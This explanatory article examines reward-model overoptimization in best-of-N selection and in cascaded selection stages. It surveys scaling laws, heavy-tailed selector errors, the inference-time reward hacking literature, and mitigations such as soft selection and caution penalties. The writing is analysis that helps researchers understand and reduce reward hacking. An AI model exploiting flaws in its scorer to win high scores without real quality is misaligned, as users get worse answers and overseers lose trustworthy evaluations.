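# How overoptimization compounds across cascaded best-of-N selection stages

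## Best-of-N selection and what a cascade is

Best-of-N selection can improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The answers usually differ because text generation is random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The probabilities of all the complete texts the model could produce for a prompt make up its *output distribution*. Some of those texts are much better than others, and drawing more of them raises the chance of getting a good one.

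People are too slow and expensive to pick out the best answer for every prompt, so developers use a learned score, most often from a *reward model*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a reward model as a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A *verifier* has the narrower job of checking whether a solution is right. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) grades verifiers by how many wrong programs they reject. The line between reward models and verifiers is blurry in practice, and *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists both, along with language models acting as judges, as possible sources of the score. Here, *selector* means any learned score used to choose among answers, and *candidate* means anything it may select.

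### Four candidates and one wrong winner

Suppose N is four. The model writes four answers, A to D, and the selector scores each on a ten-point scale. The table also gives each answer's *true quality*, meaning whatever the selection should improve. A working system does not have these values. Experimenters get them by checking each answer, or by using the score of a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgment.

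| Candidate | True quality | Selector error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| C | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| D | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The system returns B, although C is the best answer. The *selector error* is the score minus the true quality. It averages zero over these four candidates, but B's score is two points too high. A candidate gets the top score partly by being good and partly by having a lucky error, so the winner's error tends to be positive even when the average error is zero. The *overestimation* is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality because the system chose it for its score. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

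B's true quality is 7, half a point above the pool average of 6.5, so selection still did better than a random draw would on average. But B is a point worse than C. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes the winner's curse from regret. The winner's curse compares the selected option's estimate with its own true value, while regret depends only on which option the experimenter picked. Telling the user that B's true quality is 7 would correct the overestimate but would not change the regret.

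*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the standard result for how much of a winner's lead is real when qualities and errors are normally distributed. The real share of the winner's lead over the pool average equals the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores, leaving out any error common to the whole pool. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of four candidates scores about 1.46 above average, of which 0.73 is real and 0.73 is overestimation. With sixteen candidates, each half grows to about 1.25, so the chosen answer is better but its score is also more inflated. Hu and Tang checked this split on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small test set. With 16 test items, the real share of the measured lead ranged from 1%, which is close to picking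 at random, to 51%, depending on the setting.

*Overoptimization*, which is worse than overestimation, is the range in which more selection raises the score but lowers true quality. Gao and his co-authors use the term for the pattern they measured, in which a gold score first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Overestimation alone cannot produce that fall. They show that if the error is independent normal noise and true quality is also normal, expected true quality keeps rising with the score, so a decline requires a different kind of error. Some errors do no harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a selector that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every candidate but still ranks them perfectly.

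A selector can look accurate for reasons that don't help best-of-N. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the agreement came from differences between prompts, since some tended to get better answers than others, and this doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-4 selection using GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

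The judge also used only about twenty distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg had the same model compare answers head to head, on 7,000 pairs, the captured share for choices between two answers rose from 21% to 61%. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, since four candidates make six pairs and a hundred make 4,950. An obvious way to reduce the work is to give every candidate a quick score, keep a few, and carefully compare only those.

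### Four forms of cascade

A *cascade* is two or more selections in sequence, each acting on what the previous one kept. People usually build cascades to save compute, but an early mistake can be final. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) state in *LLM-as-an-Improver* that no selector can return a correct answer from a pool that contains none. In a cascade that only discards candidates, each stage passes on a smaller pool, so the best achievable accuracy can fall at every stage and never rises.

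In a *tournament cascade*, one selector picks the best of each group and another picks the best of the group winners. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes GenCluster, a system much like this, built for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. GenCluster generates 5,000 programs for each part of a problem and groups those that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. The program with the longest reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its answer) represents its group. A language model then compares the representatives in pairs, and GenCluster ranks the groups by their representatives' wins. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem, so the last stage produces an order of submission instead of a single winner.

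Trace length is a crude first selector, and it isn't learned. Used alone on the ungrouped programs, it scored 277 points out of 600, fewer than the 300 from random choice. It helped inside the cascade, where the full system scored 447, compared with 406 when random programs represented the groups. A selector's performance on a whole pool may therefore be a poor guide to what it adds at one stage of a cascade, although six contest problems are weak evidence for that.

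A knockout bracket is the same idea with groups of two and more rounds. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a panel of verifiers votes on each match. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one learned critic decides every match by majority vote over four sampled judgments. With sixteen candidates, the same critic would judge four successive rounds. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between samples, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

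In a *filter cascade*, one selector keeps the top *k* candidates from the whole pool, and a second picks the best of those *k*. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that repairs reported faults in real software projects. For each fault, the system writes ten candidate edits and ten test scripts, runs every test on every edit, and keeps the three edits that pass the most tests. A language model then writes more tests to tell those three apart and chooses one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such faults, the cascade fixed 57.4%. Random choice among the ten edits would have fixed 45.8% and perfect choice 69.8%, so the cascade achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

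A simpler version, in which the model just reads the edits and chooses one, gave a more telling result. The model did worse than counting passed tests when given all ten edits, but better when given only the three that the tests had kept. So the filter improved the second selector's choices as well as saving money. *Flash-BoN* (2026), which applies the same method to generated images and video, warns that the design depends on the best candidate surviving the first pass.

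*Gates* accept or reject a candidate without ranking it, and a candidate must pass every gate in a series. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses gates to decide when a proof is finished. The verifier is a language model told to grade strictly, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes all five verification runs. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang report, from experience rather than measurement, that the verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. This is plausible when the verifier misses an error by chance, but much less so when an argument misleads it in the same way on every run, because all five gates are the same verifier.

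Other pipelines use different kinds of gates. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used a model's verification to narrow down its attempts on 700 conjectures listed as open, and human experts judged the remaining attempts. In *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), a new program moves on to harder tests only after promising results on all the easier ones. Those tests are ordinary code, so selection depends less on a learned score that could be exploited. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three "testing gates", but the middle one doesn't behave like a gate because it returns the share of tests passed.

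The remaining form is *step-by-step selection during generation*. The system scores partial solutions, keeps the most promising ones, and lets the model continue only from those. A *process reward model* is a learned score for partial solutions, and in a *beam search* the number kept at each step is the *beam width*. Ehrlich and his co-authors mention two software-repair systems of this kind, SWE-search and CodeStory, which search a tree of intermediate states using a model's estimate of each state's value. *Satori-SWE* (2025) does something similar with complete drafts. In each round the model writes M versions of a software patch, a reward model guides the choice of K of them, and those K go into the prompt for the next round. Unlike the other forms, this one creates new candidates along the way, so the pool can improve. But every new candidate is built from ones the scorer already favoured,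 and the same scorer then evaluates it.

### What it would mean for errors to compound

One selector can choose the best of sixteen candidates in a single step. In a cascade, one selector can choose the best of each group of four, and another can choose the best of the four winners. Both procedures return one candidate in sixteen, so they are equally strict in that sense. KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the original model's, allows comparisons where counting candidates does not. For any cascade, the question is how the error of the final choice compares with that of a single, equally strict selection, given each selector's errors. This error may be the final choice's overestimation or its shortfall in true quality, and the two need not increase or decrease together.

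If both stages use the same selector, and it always gives the same candidate the same score, the best of the four group winners is also the best of the sixteen, so the cascade makes no difference. The cascade can change the result only if judgments differ between the stages, and then it matters how much error the selectors have in common (their *shared error*). Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models chains of fallible judges, such as hiring panels and juries of language models. When judges' scores are averaged, independent noise shrinks as the number of judges grows, but shared error does not. A judge who sits at two stages brings the same bias to both. Shared error is therefore the first thing to look for in a cascade, although the result for averages does not carry over unchanged, because a cascade does not average its selectors' scores.

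To say that overoptimization compounds can mean several things. One is that the selectors' errors, measured in points on a quality scale, add up. If the first stage picks a candidate that its selector scores 0.7 points too high, and the second stage's selector also scores that candidate 0.7 points too high, the sum of the two scores is 1.4 points too high.

Another claim is that odds multiply. If a gate receives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and passes 90% of the right and 30% of the wrong, then 90 right and 30 wrong remain. The odds that a surviving answer is right rise from 1:1 to 3:1. A second gate with the same rates and independent errors leaves 81 right and 9 wrong, or 9:1. Compounding helps here, but it would hurt if each stage tripled the odds of some flaw that the selectors happened to reward. It also depends heavily on independence, because a second gate that made the same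 decisions as the first would leave the odds at 3:1. Tomihari and Ichikawa's system combines repeated judgments by adding log odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds, but they warn that this is only a heuristic because the judgments may be dependent.

The same two gates also show how survival probabilities multiply. A right answer passes the first gate with probability 0.9 and both with probability 0.81, so the chain loses 19 of the 100 right answers, but the answers that survive are far more likely to be right. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) reports real counts for a tournament of this sort, in which a language model cuts 151 scientific papers to 40 and then to ten, looking for one known to be relevant. Over 1,300 queries, the first round lost that paper 108 times and the second 134 times, leaving 1,058. The survival rates are 91.7% and 88.8%, which multiply to the overall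 rate of 81.4%. The product is exact only because the second rate is measured only on papers that survived the first round. Multiplying rates measured separately on fresh pools would assume that a paper's chance of surviving the second round doesn't depend on whether it survived the first.

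## One selector: how true quality rises and falls with N

To tell whether chained selections compound their errors, we first need to know how a single selector behaves as N grows. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then selected among candidate answers written by a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

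This design makes measurement inexpensive, but it counts only the selector's failures to match the gold model and misses any gaps between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results might not carry over to selectors that imitate people.

### The best-of-N law

The team measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For best-of-N the divergence grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so d rises slowly, to about 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The winner's average gold score, counted from the average of a random draw, followed a simple formula:

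R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at values of N up to 1,000, and it predicted the new part of the curve well when they then ran an experiment up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1.0 when N is about 150, and falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. Overshooting the best N by a factor of seven lowers the gain by only about 5%, because d depends on N only through a logarithm.

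The law describes averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts vary much more. One test question was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidates, the selector picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored far higher, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

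Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In that setting, the gold score followed R(d) = d(α − β log d), which falls more gently than the best-of-N curve because log d grows more slowly than d. But reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the selector's own score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods optimize. The same caution applies when comparing cascades with single selections.

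Larger selectors did better, with β falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically as selector size grew. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, selectors of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clean trend. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. Candidates from a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection because they started out better, but their gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

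Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens if developers split reinforcement learning into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is larger by βd log k than with a single round. Repetition would help here because each round has a selector fitted to the current outputs. Nobody had tested the assumptions, and the extra gain recovers only losses from the β term.

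### How much the training data allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the missing law for training data from a simple model. The model has a huge stock of possible answers, each with a quality drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is relevant. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so on average at most 2pM of those are relevant. The comparisons contain no information about answers outside this set, so choosing one of them yields only average quality. Even a perfect selector therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like σ√(2 log 2pM).

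A separate argument covers the strength of selection. If selection may move the output distribution by at most K nats, the expected gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the gain is at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a selector that reach this ceiling to within a constant factor. They recommend letting K grow with log pM. For best-of-N, this means letting N grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, though p is a stylized quantity that nobody knows in practice.

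The ceiling levels off as K grows but doesn't fall. In the proof, the selector that approaches this ceiling scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, and selecting more strictly by such a score never lowers quality on average. The law therefore describes what a good selector could achieve. Average quality can fall only if the selector's scores are less well calibrated than these.

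The team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and selectors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the selectors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, had each choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak gain, meaning the gain at the best N. For the smallest selectors, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. When realistic noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller selector sizes explained between 94.7% and 96.3%.

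This is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the specific form √log M. Plain log M fitted the smallest selectors about as well (99.0%), because log M and √log M are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. √log M fitted clearly better only for the two larger selectors with noiseless labels. If the gain were strictly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

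### Why noise alone does not cause the fall

Independent normal noise can't make quality fall, as the previous section noted, but it does shrink the gain. Suppose true quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its average. A candidate with score s then has expected quality ρs. The winner's score is the highest of N standard normal draws. If m(N) is the expected value of that maximum, the winner's expected quality is ρ × m(N). For any positive ρ, this grows with every extra candidate, but the gain is small when ρ is low.

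| N | m(N) | Gain if ρ = 0.7 | Gain if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.65 |

The model also explains the linear term in the best-of-N law, but not the term that makes true quality fall. The ratio of m(N) to d barely changes, from 1.29 at N = 4 to 1.33 at N = 1,000, so the gain is close to a straight line in d with a slope of about 1.3ρ. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, normal noise lowers α and leaves β at roughly zero. They attribute β mostly to selection pushing outputs outside the range of the selector's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the selector may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

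*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this without assuming normal distributions. It sorts all the answers a model might give to a prompt by score and defines Q(u) as the average true quality at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner's percentile has the density N × u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. The winner's expected quality is the average of Q weighted by this density, so the effect of N depends only on the shape of Q, and mostly on its top end.

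An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and it then changes average quality by the difference in Q between the old winner's percentile and its own. Increasing N can therefore lower average quality only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring candidates are worse on average than those scoring slightly lower. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can shift the average result at N = 16 by at most 1.6% of the whole range of quality, but at N = 10,000 it determines nearly all of the average result. The overall correlation between score and quality can be high in both cases.

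### Errors that make high scores uninformative

Q can turn down when the error distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a score that is the sum of true quality and such an error, independent of quality. They select candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and raising this threshold is analogous to raising N. They prove that as the threshold goes to infinity, the average quality of the selected candidates returns to that of a random candidate.

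The theorem also requires quality to have a finite average. The error must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, at high thresholds, the probability that quality exceeds the threshold must be smaller than the probability that the error does, by more than a factor of the threshold. Under these conditions, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error attached to an ordinary candidate. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

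Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve this problem in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. It does this by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. Best-of-N doesn't produce that model, but the result shows that a small divergence doesn't, in general, guarantee a small overestimation.

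To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. The team also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores and found only modest scores. The evidence points to thin tails, though they measured scores rather than errors and could not search every possible text.

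Thin-tailed independent error therefore doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on quality. In their example, only candidates within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. That error is normal and averages zero at every level of quality, but a very high score still indicates a candidate at most one standard deviation better than average, because better candidates have no error to raise their scores.

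Gui and colleagues go further, assuming that quality has a highest and lowest possible value. If the errors are normal but vary most for the worst candidates, the highest scores go to the worst candidates, and best-of-N does worse than picking at random once N is large enough. The table gives their results for four kinds of error.

| Selector error | Winner's quality as N grows without limit | Effect of raising N |
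|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread for all candidates | Best possible | Never harmful |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | A plateau above the average | Never harmful, eventually useless |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, log-normal) | Average of a random draw | Harmful after a peak, if any N beats a random draw |
| Normal, with the spread largest at one level of quality | That level of quality | Can end below a random draw |

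In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the cases behaved as the theory predicts. A stronger correlation between score and quality moved the peak of a heavy-tailed curve and made the fall smaller, but did not eliminate it. Some predicted falls would appear only with more than 512 candidates. For example, Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has a heavy tail but is so close to normal that the curve was still rising at 512. In one of the simulations with uneven spread, true quality under best-of-N eventually fell even though the selector ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

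### Whether the fall appears, and at what N

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that true quality under best-of-N can follow only four patterns as N grows: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. That would make the best N easy to find, since one could stop increasing N at the first decline.

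As stated, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose a candidate is good if its score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and is worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good candidate 49% of the time at N = 1, 90% at N = 10, only 10% at N = 1,000, and almost always at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds: the best-of-N curve cannot have more turns than Q. The four shapes therefore cover every selector for which Q turns at most once. That may well be the usual case, but someone has to check it for each selector.

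Gui and colleagues examined how often real selectors show a fall in true quality, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models, on five kinds of task with checkable answers. They tested 13 reward models on each task, for 65 combinations. The top-scoring eighth of candidates was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing short Python programs. Eurus-RM-7B showed the classic pattern, with a peak at N = 2 and a loss of 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three other reward models lowered quality from the start, and the worst of them lost 17 points by N = 32.

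These results are consistent with the declines in true quality that Gao and colleagues found. Many of their selectors were far smaller, and they tested much larger N. A pool of 32 candidates can't reveal a defect that only matters at N = 500, and Gui and colleagues stress that no finite pool can show that a curve keeps rising beyond the pool's size.

They also deliberately caused a fall in accuracy by changing the selector's input. With the full question and answer as input, the Tulu-3 reward model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems peaked at N = 64 and did not clearly decline after that. When the team gave it the answer alone, the peak moved to N = 4, and accuracy had dropped by 6 points at N = 256. The change of format was probably at least partly responsible, because the clear fall disappeared when the team masked the question but kept the usual conversation layout. Q therefore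 depends on both the selector and the inputs it receives. In a cascade, the second selector receives a pool that the first has already changed, so a curve measured on fresh candidates may not describe how the second selector performs on that pool.

As a practical test, Gui and colleagues compute the *tail excess*, the average quality of the top-scoring candidates minus the average of the whole pool. If it is negative on half of the data, they cap N at the value that worked best there and check the cap on the other half. The tail excess was very good at identifying the cases where a cap would help. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This somewhat weakens the argument that averages over the whole pool hide the danger. The tail excess also indicates which values of N are at risk, but it requires some candidates with known true quality.

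### Making a single stage safer

Capping N is the simplest precaution. A gentler one is *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes each candidate's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the paper's bound implies that the KL divergence stays below λ nats for any N, so the choice of λ limits how strong the selection can get.

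In the previous section's example of four candidates, the selector scored B at 9, although its true quality was 7, and scored C, the best candidate, at 7. With λ = 1, soft selection picks B 85% of the time and C about 12%, and the average quality is 7.07, slightly better than the 7 from always picking B. With λ = 0.5, the average falls to 6.99 because soft selection picks weak candidates too often. Softening helps only to the extent that the top scores are misleading, which is consistent with Aminian and colleagues' finding that it helps most when the selector is poor.

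Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing λ. It needs a sample of answers with both the selector's score and the true quality, and it searches for the selection strength at which a slight increase would not change true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which score percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers. The same algorithm can find the best N for ordinary best-of-N. It needs the true-quality labels only once, but if the quality curve has several turning points, it may return the wrong one.

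Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N with a tuned λ on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Their selector was perfect except in the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about N = 50 on, the tuned method gave roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on labels from a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning λ prevented true quality from falling with N in the cases where it otherwise would have. When a selector's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the selector.

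On the five tasks that Gui and colleagues studied, a soft rule based on ranks gained 0.7 percentage points over ordinary best-of-32, and their cap on N gained 0.9. In the six bad combinations of selector and task, both gained about 9 points. The two methods perform about equally well, and most of the benefit comes from noticing that a selector is bad at a particular task.

Another approach is to distrust rare candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the shortfall of best-of-N grows in proportion to √N times the selector's typical error. Suppose an answer has a 3/N chance of appearing in each draw. When N is large, the selector can badly misjudge that answer and still have a small average squared error. But N draws will include the answer at least 95% of the time, and the selector will pick it if its score is high enough. As N grows, the answer can be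 rarer, so the selector's error on it can be larger without raising the average.

That paper's remedy is a "pessimistic" selection rule, which keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the language model's own. It penalizes the χ² divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when the probability of any one answer rises steeply. Quality then doesn't fall as N grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find the rule too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. They report that it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block worked on both methods, which makes the criticism easier to believe. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require finding the right N.

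Yu and colleagues propose a penalty that varies by answer, which they call *caution*. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on atypical answers, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts and the language model's own answers, but no labels.

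The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per question. The small network learned only from school math problems (GSM8K), so the other two benchmarks show how well the penalty works on unfamiliar questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best, then N = 512 | MATH-500: best, then N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, then N = 512 |
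|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak as well. On the two harder benchmarks, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. These results reflect the reward model's flaws as much as the penalty's merits, since a selector that takes accuracy down to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is actively choosing wrong answers. In one example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model gave a top score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. This suggests that some of the gain may come from rewarding the right format, which would help less on tasks without a required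 format.

Larger networks predicted the reward model's activations with about half the error but made a worse penalty. Accuracy at the best N fell from around 82% to around 80%, because the larger networks also predicted well on unusual answers and so failed to flag them. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a randomly initialized network worked much worse, with accuracy of at most 74.9% at N = 512. The penalty therefore depends on the same internal features as the score it corrects, and may miss an error when those features make a strange answer look ordinary.

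## How much selection pressure a chain of stages applies

The one-selector law has a single input, the distance that selection has moved the output distribution, so using it on a cascade requires the distance for the whole chain. Write π0 for the original model's distribution and π for the distribution of the answers a system returns. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π0. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers the system returns:

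KL(π from π0) = average under π of log(π/π0)

If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If the system returns only a quarter of the original outputs and makes each of them four times as likely, the divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

### The value for one selection

As the previous section noted, the winner's score percentile u has density N × u^(N−1), while a random draw's has density 1. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore log N + (N−1) log u. For a random draw, −log u averages 1, and the winner has the smallest of N such values, which averages 1/N. The divergence is then

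log N − (N−1)/N.

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Treating it as exact assumes that no two draws tie, and repeated answers break that assumption. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of one answer. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases.

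The gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most common answer. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the gap is negligible for them at moderate N. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already far from the true value at about N = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Cascades that select among short pieces of text are more prone to this error than those that select among complete answers.

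### Two selections in sequence

Let π1 be the distribution after the first stage and π2 the distribution after the second. Splitting the logarithm gives a chain rule:

KL(π2 from π0) = KL(π2 from π1) + average under π2 of log(π1/π0)

The last term has the same form as the first stage's own divergence, except that it averages over the answers that survive both stages. It is larger than that divergence if the second selector gives higher scores to the answers that the first stage had already made much more likely, and smaller if it gives them lower scores.

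In a tournament with 16 groups of 16 candidates, the first selector picks a winner from each group, and the second picks one of the 16 winners. The three cases in the table are calculated from the chain rule, not measured in an experiment, and assume that no scores tie.

| Second selector's ranking | KL(π2 from π1) | Average of log(π1/π0) | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first selector's | 1.84 | 2.71 | 4.55 |
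| Independent of the first selector's | 1.84 | 1.84 | 3.67 |
| Reverse of the first selector's | 1.84 | −0.40 | 1.44 |

In the top row, the tournament is equivalent to best-of-256. *BOND* (2024) uses this identity to train a model to imitate best-of-N selection. Each round trains the model to produce the best of, for example, two of its own outputs, and the next round starts from the newly trained model, so ten rounds aim at best-of-1,024.

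The two stages' divergences add up exactly only in the middle row, where the selectors' scores are independent. This is a strong condition because it covers the whole scores, not just their errors. Two selectors that both track true quality will usually agree to some extent, which puts the total between 3.67 and 4.55. In the bottom row, the two selections together move the distribution less than either would alone, because the second partly undoes the first.

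### One pool has a ceiling, but new text does not

Suppose a system draws N candidates and returns one of them, using any number of selectors in any order. It can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the candidates, and the chance of this is at most N times the answer's original probability. Selection therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. Aminian and colleagues derive the same upper bound for a single best-of-N selection by taking the limit of their bound for soft best-of-N.

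The true ceiling is almost one nat lower. The system can return an answer from a set with total probability q only if the pool contains at least one such answer, which happens with probability 1 − (1−q)^N. Best-of-N without ties reaches this maximum for every set of top-scoring answers, so no other procedure on the same pool can concentrate the outputs more. Its divergence, log N − (N−1)/N, is therefore the limit for every cascade on that pool. CodeMonkeys, a software-repair system that chose among ten candidate edits, could not exceed 1.40 nats however many tests and judges it used.

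Beirami and colleagues analyse a system that generates answers until one reaches a required score, rather than choosing from a fixed pool. If a share w of answers qualifies, the divergence is log(1/w). When one answer in sixteen qualifies, the divergence is 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Both methods use sixteen draws on average. When two such requirements are applied in series, their divergences add exactly, provided that the second pass rate is measured on answers that passed the first. If a quarter of answers pass the first check and a quarter of those pass the second, the total is again 2.77 nats.

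Generating new text between selections has a much larger effect. Suppose the system writes an answer in 24 steps, sampling four continuations at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most the number of steps times the one-stage value, which here is 24 × 0.636, or about 15.3 nats. The total comes close to this bound if the four continuations at each step are almost always distinct.

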